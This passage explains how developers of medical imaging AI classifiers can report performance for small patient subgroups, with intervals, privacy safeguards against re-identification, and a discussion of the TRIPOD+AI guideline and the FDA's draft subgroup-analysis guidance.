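One reason to withhold a result based on four patients is that readers may take the percentage seriously, and they often forget the interval around it. A sensitivity of 50% (2 out of 4) may alarm them and 100% (4 out of 4) may reassure them, but both results are compatible with a true sensitivity of 80%.

Privacy is a stronger reason. MIMIC-IV-ECHO includes one patient recorded as Korean. If a paper reported that the classifier had flagged 0 of 1 Korean positives, anyone who knew the patient was in the dataset would learn the diagnosis. Removing that row from the table may not help, because if the paper gives the overall counts and those for every other group, readers can find the missing counts by subtraction. Publishing only an interval doesn't help either, because a Wilson interval of 15% to 85% can come only from 2 out of 4.

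The main argument for publishing small results is that other researchers can combine them. Ten studies with 14 positives each have 140 in total, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. This works only if all ten publish their counts. If developers can choose which small groups to report, they are likely to leave out the bad results, which would make the combined estimate too high.

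The developer should therefore publish results for small subgroups unless doing so would identify someone. It is better to report counts ("2 of 4") than percentages, and to avoid ranking the groups. If privacy prevents publication, the developer can share the counts with the regulator, or with researchers who agree to keep them confidential and publish only combined results. For the smallest groups, a specialist could also review every scan the classifier got wrong. This may reveal a cause, such as poor image quality or unusual anatomy, that the developer can look for in other patients, though it won't give a reliable error rate.

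### What to report

The table shows a minimum set of results for one subgroup, using the earlier example of 14 out of 20 positives. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | Subgroup | Everyone else | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positives flagged | 14 of 20 | 340 of 400 | – |
| Sensitivity | 70% (48% to 85%) | 85% (81% to 88%) | 15 points (−1 to 37) |
| Negatives cleared | 162 of 180 | 3,312 of 3,600 | – |
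| Specificity | 90% (85% to 94%) | 92% (91% to 93%) | 2 points (−2 to 7) |

With a margin of 5 points, fixed in advance, there is insufficient information about either gap.

The accompanying text should explain how the analyst obtained these figures:

- **Interval method.** If it is a bootstrap, the text should say whether the analyst resampled patients or images, how many resamples had an undefined result, and what the software did with them.
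- **Family of tests.** Readers need the number of groups and metrics tested, the correction used and all the uncorrected p-values. They also need to know which comparisons the analyst planned before seeing the results.
- **Detectable gap.** Roy and colleagues calculate this separately for each attribute, because one figure for the whole dataset would mislead. Their 78 subgroups had a median of 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.
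- **Excluded scans.** Some products reject low-quality images, which may be the hardest ones to classify. The FDA draft recommends checking the worst case, in which the classifier would have got them all wrong. If the product had rejected three more positives from the subgroup above, its worst-case sensitivity would be 14 out of 23, or 61%.

Item 23a of the TRIPOD+AI guideline calls for reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, but not for an interval on the performance gap between groups. Readers need that interval to tell a small difference from an uncertain one.

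The more detailed FDA draft recommends a subgroup analysis plan written before the study, a method for handling multiple tests, and confidence intervals on all performance estimates, adjusted for repeated measurements of the same patient. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and imaging equipment. If a product has several cut-offs, its labelling should include subgroup results for each.

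The FDA's web page for these recommendations marks them as a draft and "not for implementation". The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. On 1 October 2026, it made finalising the guidance one of its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Companies don't have to follow this kind of guidance even when it is final.

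Under the draft, a company that makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup should include enough patients in the study for adequate power, and the result should be statistically significant. A company that makes no such claim should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup", so that the results are meaningful.

This is a workable compromise, since requiring adequate power in every subgroup would keep most products off the market. But it also lets a company avoid the stricter standard by making no claim about a subgroup, even if it sells the product for use in everyone. The draft doesn't define a reasonable number. A minimum of 35 positive cases, for example, would give a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points at a sensitivity of 90%, and the label could list any group below the minimum as untested.
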